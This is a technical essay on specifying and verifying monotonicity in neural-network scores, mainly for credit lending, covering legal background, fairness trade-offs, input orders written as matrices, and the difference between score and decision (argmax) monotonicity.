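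| Age | 25 | 40 | 55 | 65 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 10 | 30 | 20 | 35 | 30 |

A score that never falls with age always complies with the age rule. The scheme also complies, even though its points fall between ages 40 and 55 and again between 65 and 80, because both elderly groups get at least the 30 points given to the most favoured younger group. It would not comply if 80-year-olds got 25 points.

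Neither the section nor the comments require a credit score to rise with ordinary merits, such as higher income or fewer missed payments. Under the comments, a creditor need not consider income. If it does, it may consider the amount and how long the income is likely to continue, but it may not discount income merely because it comes from part-time work or a pension.

The CFPB has recently changed other parts of Regulation B but kept the age rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the agency dropped disparate impact, the doctrine that a seemingly neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its effects. Under the new text, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and were intentionally designed or applied to do so.

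In a pending lawsuit, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and other plaintiffs argue that the change contradicts fifty years of law. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the amendments during the case, so the amendments took effect on 21 July 2026. Briefing is scheduled to run into January 2027.

Research papers nevertheless often present monotonicity as a regulatory requirement. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022), for example, describes networks that meet regulatory requirements partly by enforcing monotonicity. Lenders more clearly have a duty to explain their decisions. Wang, Lesner and colleagues (2020), in *Using Small Business Banking Data for Explainable Credit Risk Scoring*, describe this as a duty to give understandable reasons. McBurnett, Sembolini and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Analysis of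 Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, say that US lenders use explanations to tell consumers why they were refused, alert them to problems in their credit files, and assess fair lending.

Monotonicity makes this duty easier to meet. If the toy network refused the applicant on 50,000 dollars, an honest explanation would be that she earns too much. Lenders have good reason to avoid sending a letter like that, even if no rule forbids the score behind it. At the software company Intuit, Wang, Lesner and colleagues chose boosted decision trees with monotonicity constraints. On a standard measure, these separated good from bad borrowers 7% better than a traditional scorecard.

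European lenders also face both legal requirements and supervisors' expectations. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso note in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* that the EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, which puts pressure on lenders to make decisions explainable. They describe monotonicity constraints as following financial intuition and supervisors' expectations. A bank may have to take these expectations as seriously as a statute, but its specification should still record whether a given constraint comes from the law or from a supervisor.

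### Who gains and who loses from the constraints

On average, requiring monotonicity reduces a credit model's accuracy only slightly. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five public credit data sets and found losses in AUC from about zero to 2.9%. *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?* (Chen and Ye, 2023) found no loss on another credit data set. An ordinary neural network had an AUC of 79.5%, and the most constrained network had 80.2%, even though it also had to satisfy pairwise monotonicity, which here meant treating longer payment delays as more serious than shorter ones.

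An average can hide large changes for individual borrowers. In *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction*, Alonso-Robisco, Carbo and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in data from LendingClub, a US platform on which people lent to each other. They trained one boosted-tree model without constraints and another with constraints based on widely accepted relationships, such as that borrowers with a higher FICO score (a common US credit rating) have a lower risk of default. They compared each borrower's predicted probability of default under the two models.

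The constraints pulled predictions towards the average, lowering high predicted risks and raising low ones. Predicted risk fell more for borrowers who defaulted than for those who repaid, which explains why the constrained model was less accurate, though the difference appeared only in the second decimal place. According to de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, who worked on the study, the low-risk borrowers whose predicted risk rose were often younger people with higher incomes. So a constraint meant to stop the model from penalising a higher income can leave some high earners with a higher predicted risk than before.

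The constraints' effect on people's access to credit depends on the lender's cutoff for predicted risk, although the researchers conclude that the constraints would not, in principle, harm access. Suppose the average predicted risk is 15%, and the constraints move a safe borrower from 4% to 6% and a risky one from 30% to 26%. A lender that refuses anyone above 28% now accepts the risky borrower as well as the safe one, but a lender that refuses anyone above 5% now turns the safe borrower away. If interest rates depend on predicted risk, the safe borrower pays more even if she is accepted.

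### Unequal groups, proxies and contested merits

Critics can object that monotonicity leaves inequality between groups in place. If a score rises with income and one group earns less, that group will have lower scores on average. The objection holds even when a score is monotone in group membership, so that it never favours the richer of two otherwise identical students. Wang and Gupta give an example in which students get 1.5 points for one exam result and 0 for the other, regardless of poverty level. At the richer of two poverty levels, 90% of students have the result that earns points, compared with 10% at the poorer level, so the average scores are 1.35 and 0.15 respectively.

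They do prove a limit on such gaps for scores that are never negative. For each combination of the other inputs, divide its frequency among richer students by its frequency among poorer ones, and let C be the largest of these ratios. The richer group's average is then at most C times the poorer group's. By monotonicity, giving each richer student the score that a poorer student with the same other inputs would get cannot lower the richer group's average. Replacing the richer group's mix of other inputs with the poorer group's can then shrink that average by a factor of at most C. In the example, C is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the richer group's average of 1.35 is exactly nine times the poorer group's 0.15, so the limit can still allow a large gap when the groups differ a lot.

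Making a model monotone may narrow or widen a gap. In the experiment on funding appeals, the largest gap in favour of richer schools fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points with all 28 inputs, but it was already tiny. In another of Wang and Gupta's constructed examples, the smallest change that makes a score monotone widens the largest gap from 0.85 to 1.2 points.

The usual reply is that equal averages would not protect individuals either. Suppose a sports team accepts all men above a certain height and all women below it, and half of each group qualifies. Both groups have the same acceptance rate, yet tall women and short men are rejected because of their height. A designer who cares about both groups and individuals has to impose both requirements, as Cole and Williamson did in their admissions example.

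Proxies are a harder problem, because a network that is not given race can still use inputs that correlate with it, such as attendance at a historically Black university. Wang and Gupta acknowledge this and reply that statistical measures of fairness also have trouble with indirect discrimination. They also concede that their method does not apply directly to inputs with no natural order, such as addresses, photographs and voices. A network can often infer race or sex from these inputs, so a proof of monotonicity in income and payment history does not rule out discrimination through a postcode.

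People also disagree about what counts as a merit. For the German credit data, Cole and Williamson intuitively chose the constraints that more savings should never hurt an applicant and that asking for a larger loan should never help. Few people would object to these, but test scores are more contentious because wealthy schools help their pupils get better results that do not always carry over to university. A requirement that admission chances never fall as a test score rises protects pupils with higher marks whether they worked hard for them or their parents paid for the advantage.

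The right direction can also depend on what the score is for. A lender may want the score to rise with income, while a scholarship fund that favours the less fortunate wants it to fall. US organ transplant policy gives sicker patients higher priority, so the relevant input is need rather than merit. Cole and Williamson suggest asking a panel which of two people should receive the better outcome and training the model to agree with the panel's answers. This would replace the designer's intuition with the panel's, but it would also produce a list of comparisons that applicants could read and challenge.

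## Choosing which inputs move and which stay fixed

A bank that requires an applicant's score never to fall as income rises must also choose which applicants to compare, because other inputs usually change along with income. Someone who earns more may take out a mortgage or move to another region in the same year. The requirement does not cover this person if the bank compares only applicants with equal debt in the same region. Comparing applicants regardless of debt and region would cover them, but almost no useful network satisfies a requirement that strict.

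### Weak, strong and group monotonicity

Sharma and Wehrheim define a weak and a strong version of monotonicity. In the basic, weak version, a model M is monotone in input i if M(x) ≤ M(x′) for any two input vectors x and x′ that have xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and are equal in all other entries. M is strongly monotone in input i if the same inequality holds even when the other entries differ. Strong monotonicity does not require M to be strictly increasing. In the literature, "monotone" usually means the weak version.

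For incomes up to 40,000 dollars, the toy loan network is weakly monotone in income but not strongly monotone. An applicant with an income of 30,000 dollars and a debt of 10,000 scores 2, while one with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 30,000 scores 1, which most lenders would find acceptable.

Strong monotonicity in income would force the network to ignore debt. Suppose x and x′ have the same income but differ in every other respect. Then:

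- x has an income no higher than that of x′, so M(x) ≤ M(x′).
- x′ has an income no higher than that of x, so M(x′) ≤ M(x).

The two scores are therefore equal, so the score depends on income alone. If a model is strongly monotone in two inputs, and every combination of their values can occur, it must give everyone the same score.

It may not be clear from training data how restrictive strong monotonicity is. Sharma and Wehrheim's table of five bank customers is strongly monotone in both income and contract length, but a model that was strongly monotone in both over all possible customers would have to offer them all the same loan.

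Sharma and Wehrheim also define group versions, in which several chosen inputs may move together. For a loan network with three inputs, the versions compare the following pairs of applicants:

| Version | Income | Debt | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, in income | may rise | same | same |
| Strong, in income | may rise | anything | anything |
| Weak group, in income and debt | may rise | may fall | same |
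| Strong group, in income and debt | may rise | may fall | anything |

Most work on monotone networks, including that of Liu and colleagues and Sivaraman and colleagues, uses weak group monotonicity. Strong group monotonicity is less strict than strong monotonicity in one input, but the same proof shows that the model must ignore every input outside the group. Ignoring region is a mistake if default rates differ between regions, but the bank may want the model to ignore sex. Cole and Williamson's "monotonically fair" models are strongly group monotone in the applicants' qualifications, so their scores cannot depend on a protected attribute.

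### Writing the input order as a matrix

A single formula from Wurm's 2025 paper covers all four versions. It uses a matrix A with one column per input feature. An input vector y counts as at least as high as x if Ax ≤ Ay, meaning that no entry of Ay is smaller than the corresponding entry of Ax. Each row of A sets one condition on x and y.

Suppose income a may rise, debt d may fall, and region r, which the bank stores as a number, must stay the same. The first three columns of this table are the matrix:

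| a | d | r | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | a ≤ a′ | income cannot fall |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −d ≤ −d′ | debt cannot rise |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | r ≤ r′ | region number cannot fall |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −r ≤ −r′ | region number cannot rise |

For x = (5, 3, 1) and y = (6, 2, 1), Ax is (5, −3, 1, −1) and Ay is (6, −2, 1, −1). No entry falls, so y must score at least as high as x. If the second applicant lived in region 2, the last entry would fall from −1 to −2, and the property would not apply to this pair.

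The region needs two rows to hold an input fixed, because one inequality blocks movement in only one direction. Wurm uses the same pair of rows in a proof to keep an extra input constant.

Leaving out both region rows turns the property into the strong group version. Suppose a network gives an applicant 3 points in region 1 and an otherwise identical applicant 2 points in region 2, because more borrowers default in region 2. A verifier would report this pair as a counterexample, although the two applicants have the same income and debt. If the bank then retrained the network until it passed, region would no longer affect the score.

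Leaving out only the last row is harder to notice. The property then requires that the score never fall when the region number rises, so the verdict depends on how the bank numbered the regions. If the bank swapped the numbers 1 and 2, the same pair of applicants would no longer violate the property.

Missing rows make the requirement stricter, because more pairs satisfy Ax ≤ Ay. A proof still establishes the property the bank intended, but a counterexample may involve a pair the bank didn't intend to compare. Extra rows are more dangerous, because they weaken the requirement. Adding the row (−1, 0, 0), for example, would hold income fixed, so a network that penalised every raise could pass.

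A quick way to find inputs that someone forgot to constrain is to look for a non-zero change v with Av = 0. For such a v, x and x + v each count as at least as high as the other, so the network must give them equal scores. Without the region rows, v = (0, 0, 1) is such a change. If the rank of A equals the number of inputs, no such v exists. The test cannot detect a single missing region row, because the other region row is enough to give A full rank.

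Rows can also combine inputs, which helps with the applicant whose debt grows with her income. If the bank replaces the debt row with (1, −1, 0), the condition becomes a − d ≤ a′ − d′, so debt may rise by as much as income does but no more. This version lies between the weak and the strong one. The toy network satisfies it up to an income of 40,000 dollars, because its score there is max(0, a − d).

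### When one input must count more than another

Some requirements compare the effects of two inputs. A bill that is 90 days late, for example, should raise the predicted risk of default at least as much as a bill that is 30 days late. Write β for the number of long delays, γ for the number of short ones, and f for the predicted risk. Chen and Ye call f strongly pairwise monotone if, with all other inputs unchanged,

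f(β, γ + c) ≤ f(β + c, γ) for every β, every γ and every c > 0.

Weak pairwise monotonicity requires this only when β = γ. In both cases, f must also be monotone in each of the two inputs separately.

Chen and Ye use the strong version for differences in severity and the weak version for differences in time. Under the weak version, a late payment in the past two years should count at least as much as an older one if the borrower has equally many of both. But if she already has three recent late payments and no old ones, the weak version allows a first old one to count more than a fourth recent one, because it might be more informative about her.

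The strong version can be written as Ax ≤ Ay. Suppose a lender counts delays of 30–59 days, 60–89 days, and 90 days or more. Then A needs only the rows (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which total the bills at least 30, 60 and 90 days late, and none of these totals may fall from x to y. If the separate counts have no upper limit, monotonicity in this order is equivalent to strong pairwise monotonicity plus monotonicity in each count. No matrix can express the weak version, because Ax ≤ Ay depends only on y − x, whereas the condition β = γ restricts the borrower's starting values. A verifier that accepts any linear condition on the two inputs can still check the weak version.

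Chen and Ye found violations of the strong version on a public credit data set with these three counts. One of their models was an additive network, with a separate curve for each input. They had trained it to be monotone in each count and weakly pairwise monotone. Another model processed the three counts jointly and had the strong constraint as well. The table compares the contributions of late payments to predicted risk:

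| 30–59 days | 60–89 days | 90+ days | Additive network | Joint network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

Both borrowers have three late payments, but the additive network rates the one in the lower row as safer even though her delays are longer. A borrower in the upper row could therefore improve her rating by leaving her most recent bill unpaid for another month.

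This happens because the curves flatten. In the additive network, a first delay of 30–59 days adds 0.8, while a second delay of 60–89 days adds 0.3. Weak pairwise monotonicity doesn't compare these two steps because it only compares increases from equal counts. Chen and Ye prove that additive models cannot fully avoid this problem, because strong pairwise monotonicity forces the less serious input to have no effect if the more serious input's curve is flat at any point.

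They found the same pattern in the COMPAS data on reoffending, where they required a felony to count at least as much as a misdemeanour. An unconstrained additive network assigned a contribution of 0.65 to one felony plus one misdemeanour, but only 0.37 to three felonies. The network with the weaker constraints still assigned more to one of each (0.50) than to two felonies (0.37). The joint network assigned slightly less to one of each (0.53) than to two felonies (0.54), as required. The classification errors of the three networks were similar, at 34.1%, 33.5% and 34.3%, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the violations.

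These are individual entries in tables of small counts, and Chen and Ye do not report how many people in the data a violation would affect. They enforced the constraints with penalties at evenly spaced points, which they acknowledge does not certify the joint network.

For yes-or-no inputs, the weak and strong versions are the same, because the only comparison is between having one condition and having the other. In records of 299 patients with heart failure, an unconstrained additive network treated high blood pressure and diabetes as good for survival, and smoking as more dangerous than either.

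### Checking several inputs one at a time

A bank that wants its score to be monotone in both income and debt can check the two inputs together or separately. Separate checks give simpler counterexamples because only one input differs. Sivaraman and colleagues note that, on a box, a function is jointly monotone in a set of inputs exactly when no counterexample pair exists for any single input in the set, so the two approaches are equivalent there.

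To see why, suppose y is at least as high as x in k inputs and equal to it in the rest. Replacing x's values with those of y, one input at a time, gives a chain of points x, z₁, z₂, …, y. Each point mixes values from x and y, so any box that contains x and y also contains the whole chain. Each step changes only one input, so the separate checks cover it, and f(x) ≤ f(z₁) ≤ f(z₂) ≤ … ≤ f(y).

This also holds for the defendant in the COMPAS experiment by Liu and colleagues. Separate checks around that one person missed the violation, but a check over the whole box would have found it, because one step on the chain between the two people compared moves the predicted risk in the wrong direction.

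Chains also work on many domains that exclude impossible combinations. Suppose a lender requires that years of employment be at most age minus 16. A chain can go from a 30-year-old with 10 years of employment to a 40-year-old with 22 by raising age first. It cannot raise employment to 22 first, because a 30-year-old with 22 years of employment lies outside the domain. If the domain is a narrow band around a diagonal line, the chain may need many small steps that alternate between the inputs.

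For a continuous score, such as that of a ReLU network, checking monotonicity in each input separately is enough on any convex domain that has some width in every direction. Between two points x and y inside the domain, we can change one input at a time, in steps small enough to stay close to the straight line from x to y and within the domain. Points on the edge are limits of points inside, so continuity extends the result to them. Separate checks therefore suffice on the convex hull that Liu proposed for aircraft sensor data, provided no sensor reading is an exact linear function of the others.

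Checking each input separately can miss a violation of joint monotonicity when the domain has gaps that no chain of single-input changes can cross. Suppose a machine has only two operating modes, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the network outputs 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Joint monotonicity fails because the output falls when both inputs rise. But both separate checks pass, because no two points in the domain differ in only one input. A chain between the two modes would have to pass through (0, 1) or (1, 0), which are outside the domain.

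A flat domain can also prevent an input from moving alone. If a network receives card debt, other debt and their total, none of the three can change while the other two stay fixed. The bank has to check monotonicity by letting card debt and total debt fall together while other debt stays fixed.

### Matching the domain to real inputs

The matrix limits how the two inputs in a pair may differ. Both inputs must also lie in the domain, which limits each input on its own, for example by capping income. A box is a natural starting point for the domain, but several common kinds of input need more care.

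Missing values have no obvious place in an order. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) includes a credit scorecard in which the points for monthly income rise in steps from −4 for incomes up to 3,000 to 5 for the highest incomes. A missing income earns 2 points. The scorecard is monotone over known incomes, but if the lender's software stored a missing income as 0, a verifier would find a drop of 6 points between a recorded income of 0 and one of 1,000.

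The lender can exclude missing values from the domain, but then the proof does not cover the incentive to leave income blank. For example, an applicant who earns 4,000 gets −3 points if she states her income and 2 if she leaves it blank. To rule this out, the lender needs a separate requirement that no applicant can score higher by withholding her income.

Counts, such as the number of late payments, are whole numbers, but a network also computes a score for 1.5 late payments. Suppose the score should fall as late payments increase, and the scores for 1, 1.5 and 2 late payments are 3, 1 and 2. The score falls between 1 and 2 late payments, but a verifier that treats the input as continuous will report the rise between 1.5 and 2 as a counterexample. A proof of monotonicity over all real numbers in the range also covers the whole numbers. If the verifier reports a counterexample, the next step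 is to repeat the search with that input restricted to whole numbers.

A category often enters a network as several inputs, one for each possible value, with exactly one set to 1 and the others to 0. Keeping a region fixed when there are three possible regions then takes six rows in the matrix. A box that doesn't require exactly one of these inputs to be 1 and the others 0 would include an applicant who lives half in one region and half in another.

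Sharma and Wehrheim assume an order on every input, but weak monotonicity needs one only for the inputs that move. Region therefore needs no order if it stays fixed, but education may need one if it moves. If school, bachelor's degree and master's degree each have their own input, a new degree turns one input off and another on, so no single input can rise alone. The three levels can instead be ordered by comparing two weighted sums of these inputs, with the rows (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) as weights. The first sum shows whether an applicant has at least a bachelor's degree, and the second shows whether they have a master's.

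A monotonicity proof can be misleading when one input is computed from others. Suppose a network receives income a and debt d, both in units of 10,000 dollars, and the debt-to-income ratio q = d/a, and computes the score a + 20q. The score rises with income when debt and ratio are held fixed, so the network passes the usual weak check. But if an applicant owes 30,000 dollars and her income rises from 50,000 to 60,000, her ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.5 and her score falls from 17 to 16. The check misses this because it keeps her ratio at 0.6 as her income rises, which is impossible if her debt stays the same.

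The bank can fix this by letting the ratio fall while income rises and debt stays the same. Every real raise then satisfies the input order, so a proof covers all of them, and the network above fails verification. The order still includes impossible pairs of inputs, so the bank has to check whether q = d/a holds for both inputs in any counterexample. It could instead add a layer before the network to compute the ratio from income and debt, as the wildfire researchers did with fire intensity. Their layer was linear, but division is not, so a verifier limited to linear operations and ReLU units cannot represent the ratio exactly, though it can represent sums such as total debt.

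### Two meanings of "total"

Researchers use "total monotonicity" for both a property of the inputs and a property of the output. In *Partially Monotone Networks Applied to Breast Cancer Detection on Mammograms*, Velikova, Daniels and Samulski (2008) call a network totally monotone if it is monotone in every input. They contrast this with partially monotone networks, which are for problems where the output depends monotonically on most but not all inputs.

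Other papers make the same distinction in different words. *Monotone and partially monotone neural networks* (Daniels and Velikova, 2010) calls the two cases "monotone" and "partially monotone". *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) uses "full monotonicity" for the all-inputs case. Alavi and colleagues call a map "monotone", without a qualifier, only if it preserves the order when all inputs may rise together.

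"Partially monotone" is still used for a constraint on only some inputs, as in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026). That paper also warns that "monotone" has an unrelated meaning in "monotone operator" networks, where it refers to a mathematical property that keeps the network's internal calculations stable, not to whether the output rises with the input.

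Wurm uses "total" to describe the guarantee on the output. A total monotonicity rule requires that the score of a chosen output never fall when Ax ≤ Ay, and A can hold any number of inputs fixed. A loan score that never falls as income rises, while debt and region stay the same, is therefore totally monotone in Wurm's sense but only partially monotone in Velikova and colleagues' sense. From here on, "total monotonicity" has only Wurm's meaning, and "monotone in all inputs" replaces Velikova and colleagues' use of the term.

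## Choosing what must not fall: the score or the decision

The input order determines which applicants a verifier compares. The bank still has to choose whether the applicant who earns more must get at least as high a score for "approve" as the other applicant, or must be approved whenever the other applicant is. A classifier can meet one requirement and fail the other, because argmax compares the score for "approve" with the scores of the other classes, which may also change with income.

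### Two definitions

Wurm's 2025 paper defines a property of each kind for a network N, a matrix A and a class i, where N(x)ᵢ is the score of class i on input x:

- Total monotonicity: for all x and y, if Ax ≤ Ay, then N(x)ᵢ ≤ N(y)ᵢ.
- Argmax monotonicity: for all x and y, if argmax N(x) = i and Ax ≤ Ay, then argmax N(y) = i.

Total monotonicity means that the score of class i never falls when the input increases. Argmax monotonicity means that if a network assigns class i to one input, it also assigns class i to every higher input. Wurm calls argmax monotonicity simply a "monotonicity rule", although most other papers use "monotone" to describe the score.

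Neither property implies the other. Suppose a lender's network takes one input, income x, on a scale from 0 to 2, and scores two classes, "approve" and "refer to a human". Network P computes the scores (x, 2x − 1), and network Q computes (−x, 1 − 3x), with the "approve" score first in both.

| Income x | Scores of P | Choice of P | Scores of Q | Choice of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.25, −0.5) | approve | (−0.25, 0.25) | refer |
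| 0.75 | (0.75, 0.5) | approve | (−0.75, −1.25) | approve |
| 1.5 | (1.5, 2) | refer | (−1.5, −3.5) | approve |

In P, the score for "approve" always rises with income, so P is totally monotone for that class. But the score for "refer" rises twice as fast and overtakes it at an income of 1. An applicant whose income rises from 0.75 to 1.5 therefore goes from "approve" to "refer", which violates argmax monotonicity.

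In Q, the score for "approve" falls throughout, so Q is not totally monotone. But the other score falls faster. The two scores are equal at x = 0.5, and "approve" is higher from there on, so no one loses an approval because of a raise.

A bank that cares about approvals but checks the score would therefore accept P and reject Q, when it should do the opposite. A stricter condition on the scores does not fix this. Wurm's 2026 paper defines monotonicity to mean that none of the network's scores may fall, and P satisfies this condition too, since both of its scores rise.

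### Margins connect the two

Argmax depends on the differences between class scores. The margin of class i over class j is N(x)ᵢ − N(x)ⱼ. Ties aside, argmax chooses class i when all its margins are positive. As x increases, the margin of "approve" over "refer" falls in P, where it is 1 − x, and rises in Q, where it is 2x − 1.

If no margin of class i falls when the input moves up, the network is argmax monotone for class i. To prove this, suppose the network predicts class i for x, and y is at least as high as x in the input order. Every margin of class i is positive at x and at least as large at y, so every margin is also positive at y, and the network predicts class i there too.

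An engineer can meet this condition by making the score for "approve" non-decreasing in income and all the other scores non-increasing. That is stricter than necessary, as Q shows, but it only requires checking one score at a time.

The margin condition is stricter than argmax monotonicity. Suppose a third network computes (3 − x, 0). Its margin falls from 3 to 1 as income rises from 0 to 2, but it approves everyone, so nobody loses an approval. Argmax monotonicity only requires that the smallest margin never go from positive to negative as the input increases. The margin may rise and fall freely while it stays on one side of zero.

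A proof that the margins never fall therefore also proves that the decision never falls. A falling margin means only that the decision may have fallen, so the bank has to check the network's decisions for the two applicants before it concludes that one was treated unfairly.

### One score with a cut-off

Many systems compute a single score f and accept everyone whose score reaches a cut-off c. In such a system, f is totally monotone if and only if the decision is monotone at every possible cut-off.

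The score f never falls as the input rises exactly when the decision to accept inputs with f(x) ≥ c is monotone at every cut-off c. If f never falls and f(x) ≥ c, then f(y) ≥ f(x) ≥ c for every higher input y, so the system also accepts y. If f does fall somewhere, then f(y) < f(x) for some y at least as high as x. With the cut-off c = f(x), the system accepts x but refuses y, so the decision is not monotone at that cut-off. Wurm uses the same idea to turn a check of a score into a check of a decision.

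For a debt of 10,000 dollars, the toy loan network's score rises to 3 at an income of 40,000 dollars and then falls to 1 at 60,000. Suppose no applicant earns more than that. With a cut-off of 1, the bank accepts everyone who earns at least 20,000, so the decision is monotone at this level of debt. With a cut-off of 2, it accepts incomes from 30,000 to 50,000 but refuses 60,000. With any cut-off above 1 and up to 3, the bank would refuse some applicants it now accepts if they earned more.

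A proof that the score is monotonic covers every cut-off, but a bank that checks only the decision has to repeat the check whenever it changes its cut-off. Lenders change it when they want to take on more or less risk, and because this looks like a purely commercial change, nobody may check whether it has introduced a violation.

The same consideration applies to the wildfire detector. Refaeli and colleagues set the alert threshold so that the average rate of false alarms, measured on flight recordings without fires, stays within what the operator will tolerate. An operator who tolerates fewer false alarms needs a higher threshold. Because their property compares scores, their proofs hold for any threshold.

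The drawback of that flexibility is that some counterexamples may not matter at the current threshold. A weaker property excludes those by requiring only that, if the score is at or above the threshold at the original intensity, it stays there as the fire gets stronger. If the threshold is likely to change, I would check both properties, because failures of the weaker one need attention now.

### Raw scores and softmax probabilities

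In a network that applies softmax, "scores" can mean the values before or after softmax. *Towards Verifying Monotonicity and Robustness Properties for Domain-Specific DRL Algorithms* (Zangooei, Tahmasbi Arashloo and Boutaba, 2023) leaves softmax out when verifying decisions, because softmax never changes which class scores highest. An argmax property therefore means the same thing before and after softmax, but total monotonicity does not.

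The reason is that the softmax probability of a class depends only on its margins. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the margins of class i over the other classes, its probability is

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …).

When income rises in network P, the raw score for "approve" rises from 0.25 to 1.5, but the margin falls from 0.75 to −0.5 and the probability of "approve" falls from 0.68 to 0.38. In network Q, the raw score falls while the probability rises. If the specification is only "the score for approve must not fall", the same network can therefore pass or fail depending on whether the engineer applies the verifier before or after softmax.

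Using the probability solves the problem for two classes. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the decision is "approve" when its probability is above 0.5. The network then has one score and a cut-off, so the decision never falls if the probability never falls.

With three classes the argument breaks down, because the probability needed to win depends on how the other classes share the rest. Suppose a raise changes the probabilities like this:

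| | Approve | Refer | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the raise | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | approve |
| After the raise | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.00 | refer |

The last probability is rounded, since softmax never gives exactly zero. The probability of "approve" has gone up, yet the applicant has lost her approval. This could easily happen in practice. A higher income may remove the reason to refuse someone outright but leave something odd in the file that a human ought to see. Nearly all the probability of "refuse" then moves to "refer".

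If the probability of a class never falls, another class can overtake it only while that probability is 0.5 or less. Above 0.5, the other classes total less than 0.5, so none can overtake it. A lender with three classes could therefore approve only applicants whose probability of "approve" is above 0.5. Total monotonicity of the probability would then protect the approvals, but the lender would refer or refuse some applicants whom argmax would approve.

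By the formula above, if no margin of class i falls, its probability cannot fall, and a network that chose class i will keep choosing it. In the three-class example, "refer" overtook "approve", so the margin of "approve" over "refer" must have fallen.

### Which classes can have protection at once

If argmax always chooses a single class, a network can satisfy argmax monotonicity for every class only if it chooses the same class for any two comparable inputs.

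To see why, suppose the network approves one of two applicants who differ only in income and refuses the other. If the refused applicant earns more, raising income turns an approval into a refusal; otherwise, it turns a refusal into an approval. Either way, one of the two classes violates the property. The proof needs only that one of the two inputs be at least as high as the other, so it works for any input order.

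With two classes, the right requirement for the second class runs in the opposite direction. For classifiers with yes-or-no inputs, *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) requires a positive case to stay positive when some inputs change from 0 to 1, and a negative case to stay negative when some change from 1 to 0. For a lender, this means that an approved applicant must still be approved after a raise, and a refused applicant must still be refused after a pay cut. These two requirements are equivalent, because each rules out exactly the pairs in which the lender approves the lower income and refuses the higher one, so checking one of them is enough.

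A class in the middle can't have this protection in either direction. If a lender refuses applicants with low incomes, refers those with middling incomes and approves those with high incomes, then "refer" should change to "approve" as income rises and to "refuse" as it falls.

Raw scores can all rise together, as in P, but probabilities cannot because they always add up to 1. If no probability may fall, none can rise either, so the network must give the same probabilities to all comparable inputs. Anyone who applies Wurm's 2026 definition, under which no output may fall, should therefore apply it to a single risk score or to raw scores, never to softmax outputs.

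Sometimes the requirement should protect several classes as a group. Suppose a malware detector classifies programs as ransomware, spyware or benign. If an attacker adds features to ransomware and its classification changes to spyware, that is acceptable because the program is still classified as malicious. The requirement should then be that adding features never moves a program from either malicious class to benign. The corresponding margin is the higher of the two malicious scores minus the benign score. Under argmax monotonicity for "ransomware" alone, the switch to spyware would count as a violation.

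### Ties

Two networks with identical scores can get different verdicts if their software breaks ties differently. Suppose a network gives "approve" a score of 1 at every income, and gives "refer" a score equal to the income or 1, whichever is smaller. The two classes tie at every income of 1 or more.

| Tie rule | Choice below income 1 | Choice from income 1 | Argmax monotone for "approve"? |
|---|---|---|---|
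| First class in the list wins | approve | approve | yes |
| Last class in the list wins | approve | refer | no |
| Every tied class counts as chosen | approve | approve and refer | yes |

If the lender listed "refer" first, the first two verdicts would swap. The third rule is from Wurm's 2025 paper. It gives a clear answer to the mathematical question, but the lender's software must still handle an applicant whom the network both approves and refers.

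Wurm considers ties very unlikely in networks that compute with real numbers. That is reasonable when the scores are ordinary weighted sums, but some designs produce ties over whole regions. In Wurm's 2026 paper, for example, the output units also apply ReLU, so every class with a negative weighted sum scores exactly 0. If all the sums are negative, all the classes tie. Wurm does not define an argmax rule for networks whose outputs are only 0 or 1, because ties are so common in them.

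How ties are broken can also depend on the software and hardware. According to *torch.argmax*, a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, the argmax function returns the first of several tied positions. But in a PyTorch forum thread, *Why dose tensor.argmax return last index of maximum values?*, a user of version 1.6.0 reports that four equal values gave the last position, and a reply recalls that the developers fixed this in version 1.7. According to the documentation of MindSpore, another machine-learning library, the result on Ascend processors may not be the first tied position. A lender could therefore verify a network under one tie rule and run it under another after a software update or hardware change.

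Verification tools can introduce the same problem. Zangooei and colleagues encode the argmax rule as constraints for an optimisation solver, and these constraints allow either class to be chosen when two tie. Because the solver searches for violations, it may break the same tie one way for the first input and the other way for the second, and report a counterexample that the real software would never produce.

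The margin condition avoids most of these difficulties. If the software breaks ties by a fixed order of priority, it chooses class i when class i scores strictly higher than every class with higher priority and at least as high as the rest. If no margin falls when the input moves up, both conditions still hold, so the network stays argmax monotone under every fixed order. The only remaining problem is a rule that can break the same tie differently on different occasions, which the lender can rule out by writing the tie rule into its own code.

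### The decision as a score of 0 or 1

Wurm also defines a version of the network that outputs only its decisions. This classifying network has one output per class, which is 1 if the class has the highest score, alone or tied, and 0 otherwise. For an income of 0.75, network P computes the scores (0.75, 0.5), so its classifying network outputs (1, 0).

Total monotonicity of output i in the classifying network is the same as argmax monotonicity of class i in the original. Output i is always 0 or 1, so it can fall only from 1 to 0, which happens exactly when the original network chooses class i for the lower input but not for the higher one. For P, the first output goes from 1 to 0 as income passes 1.

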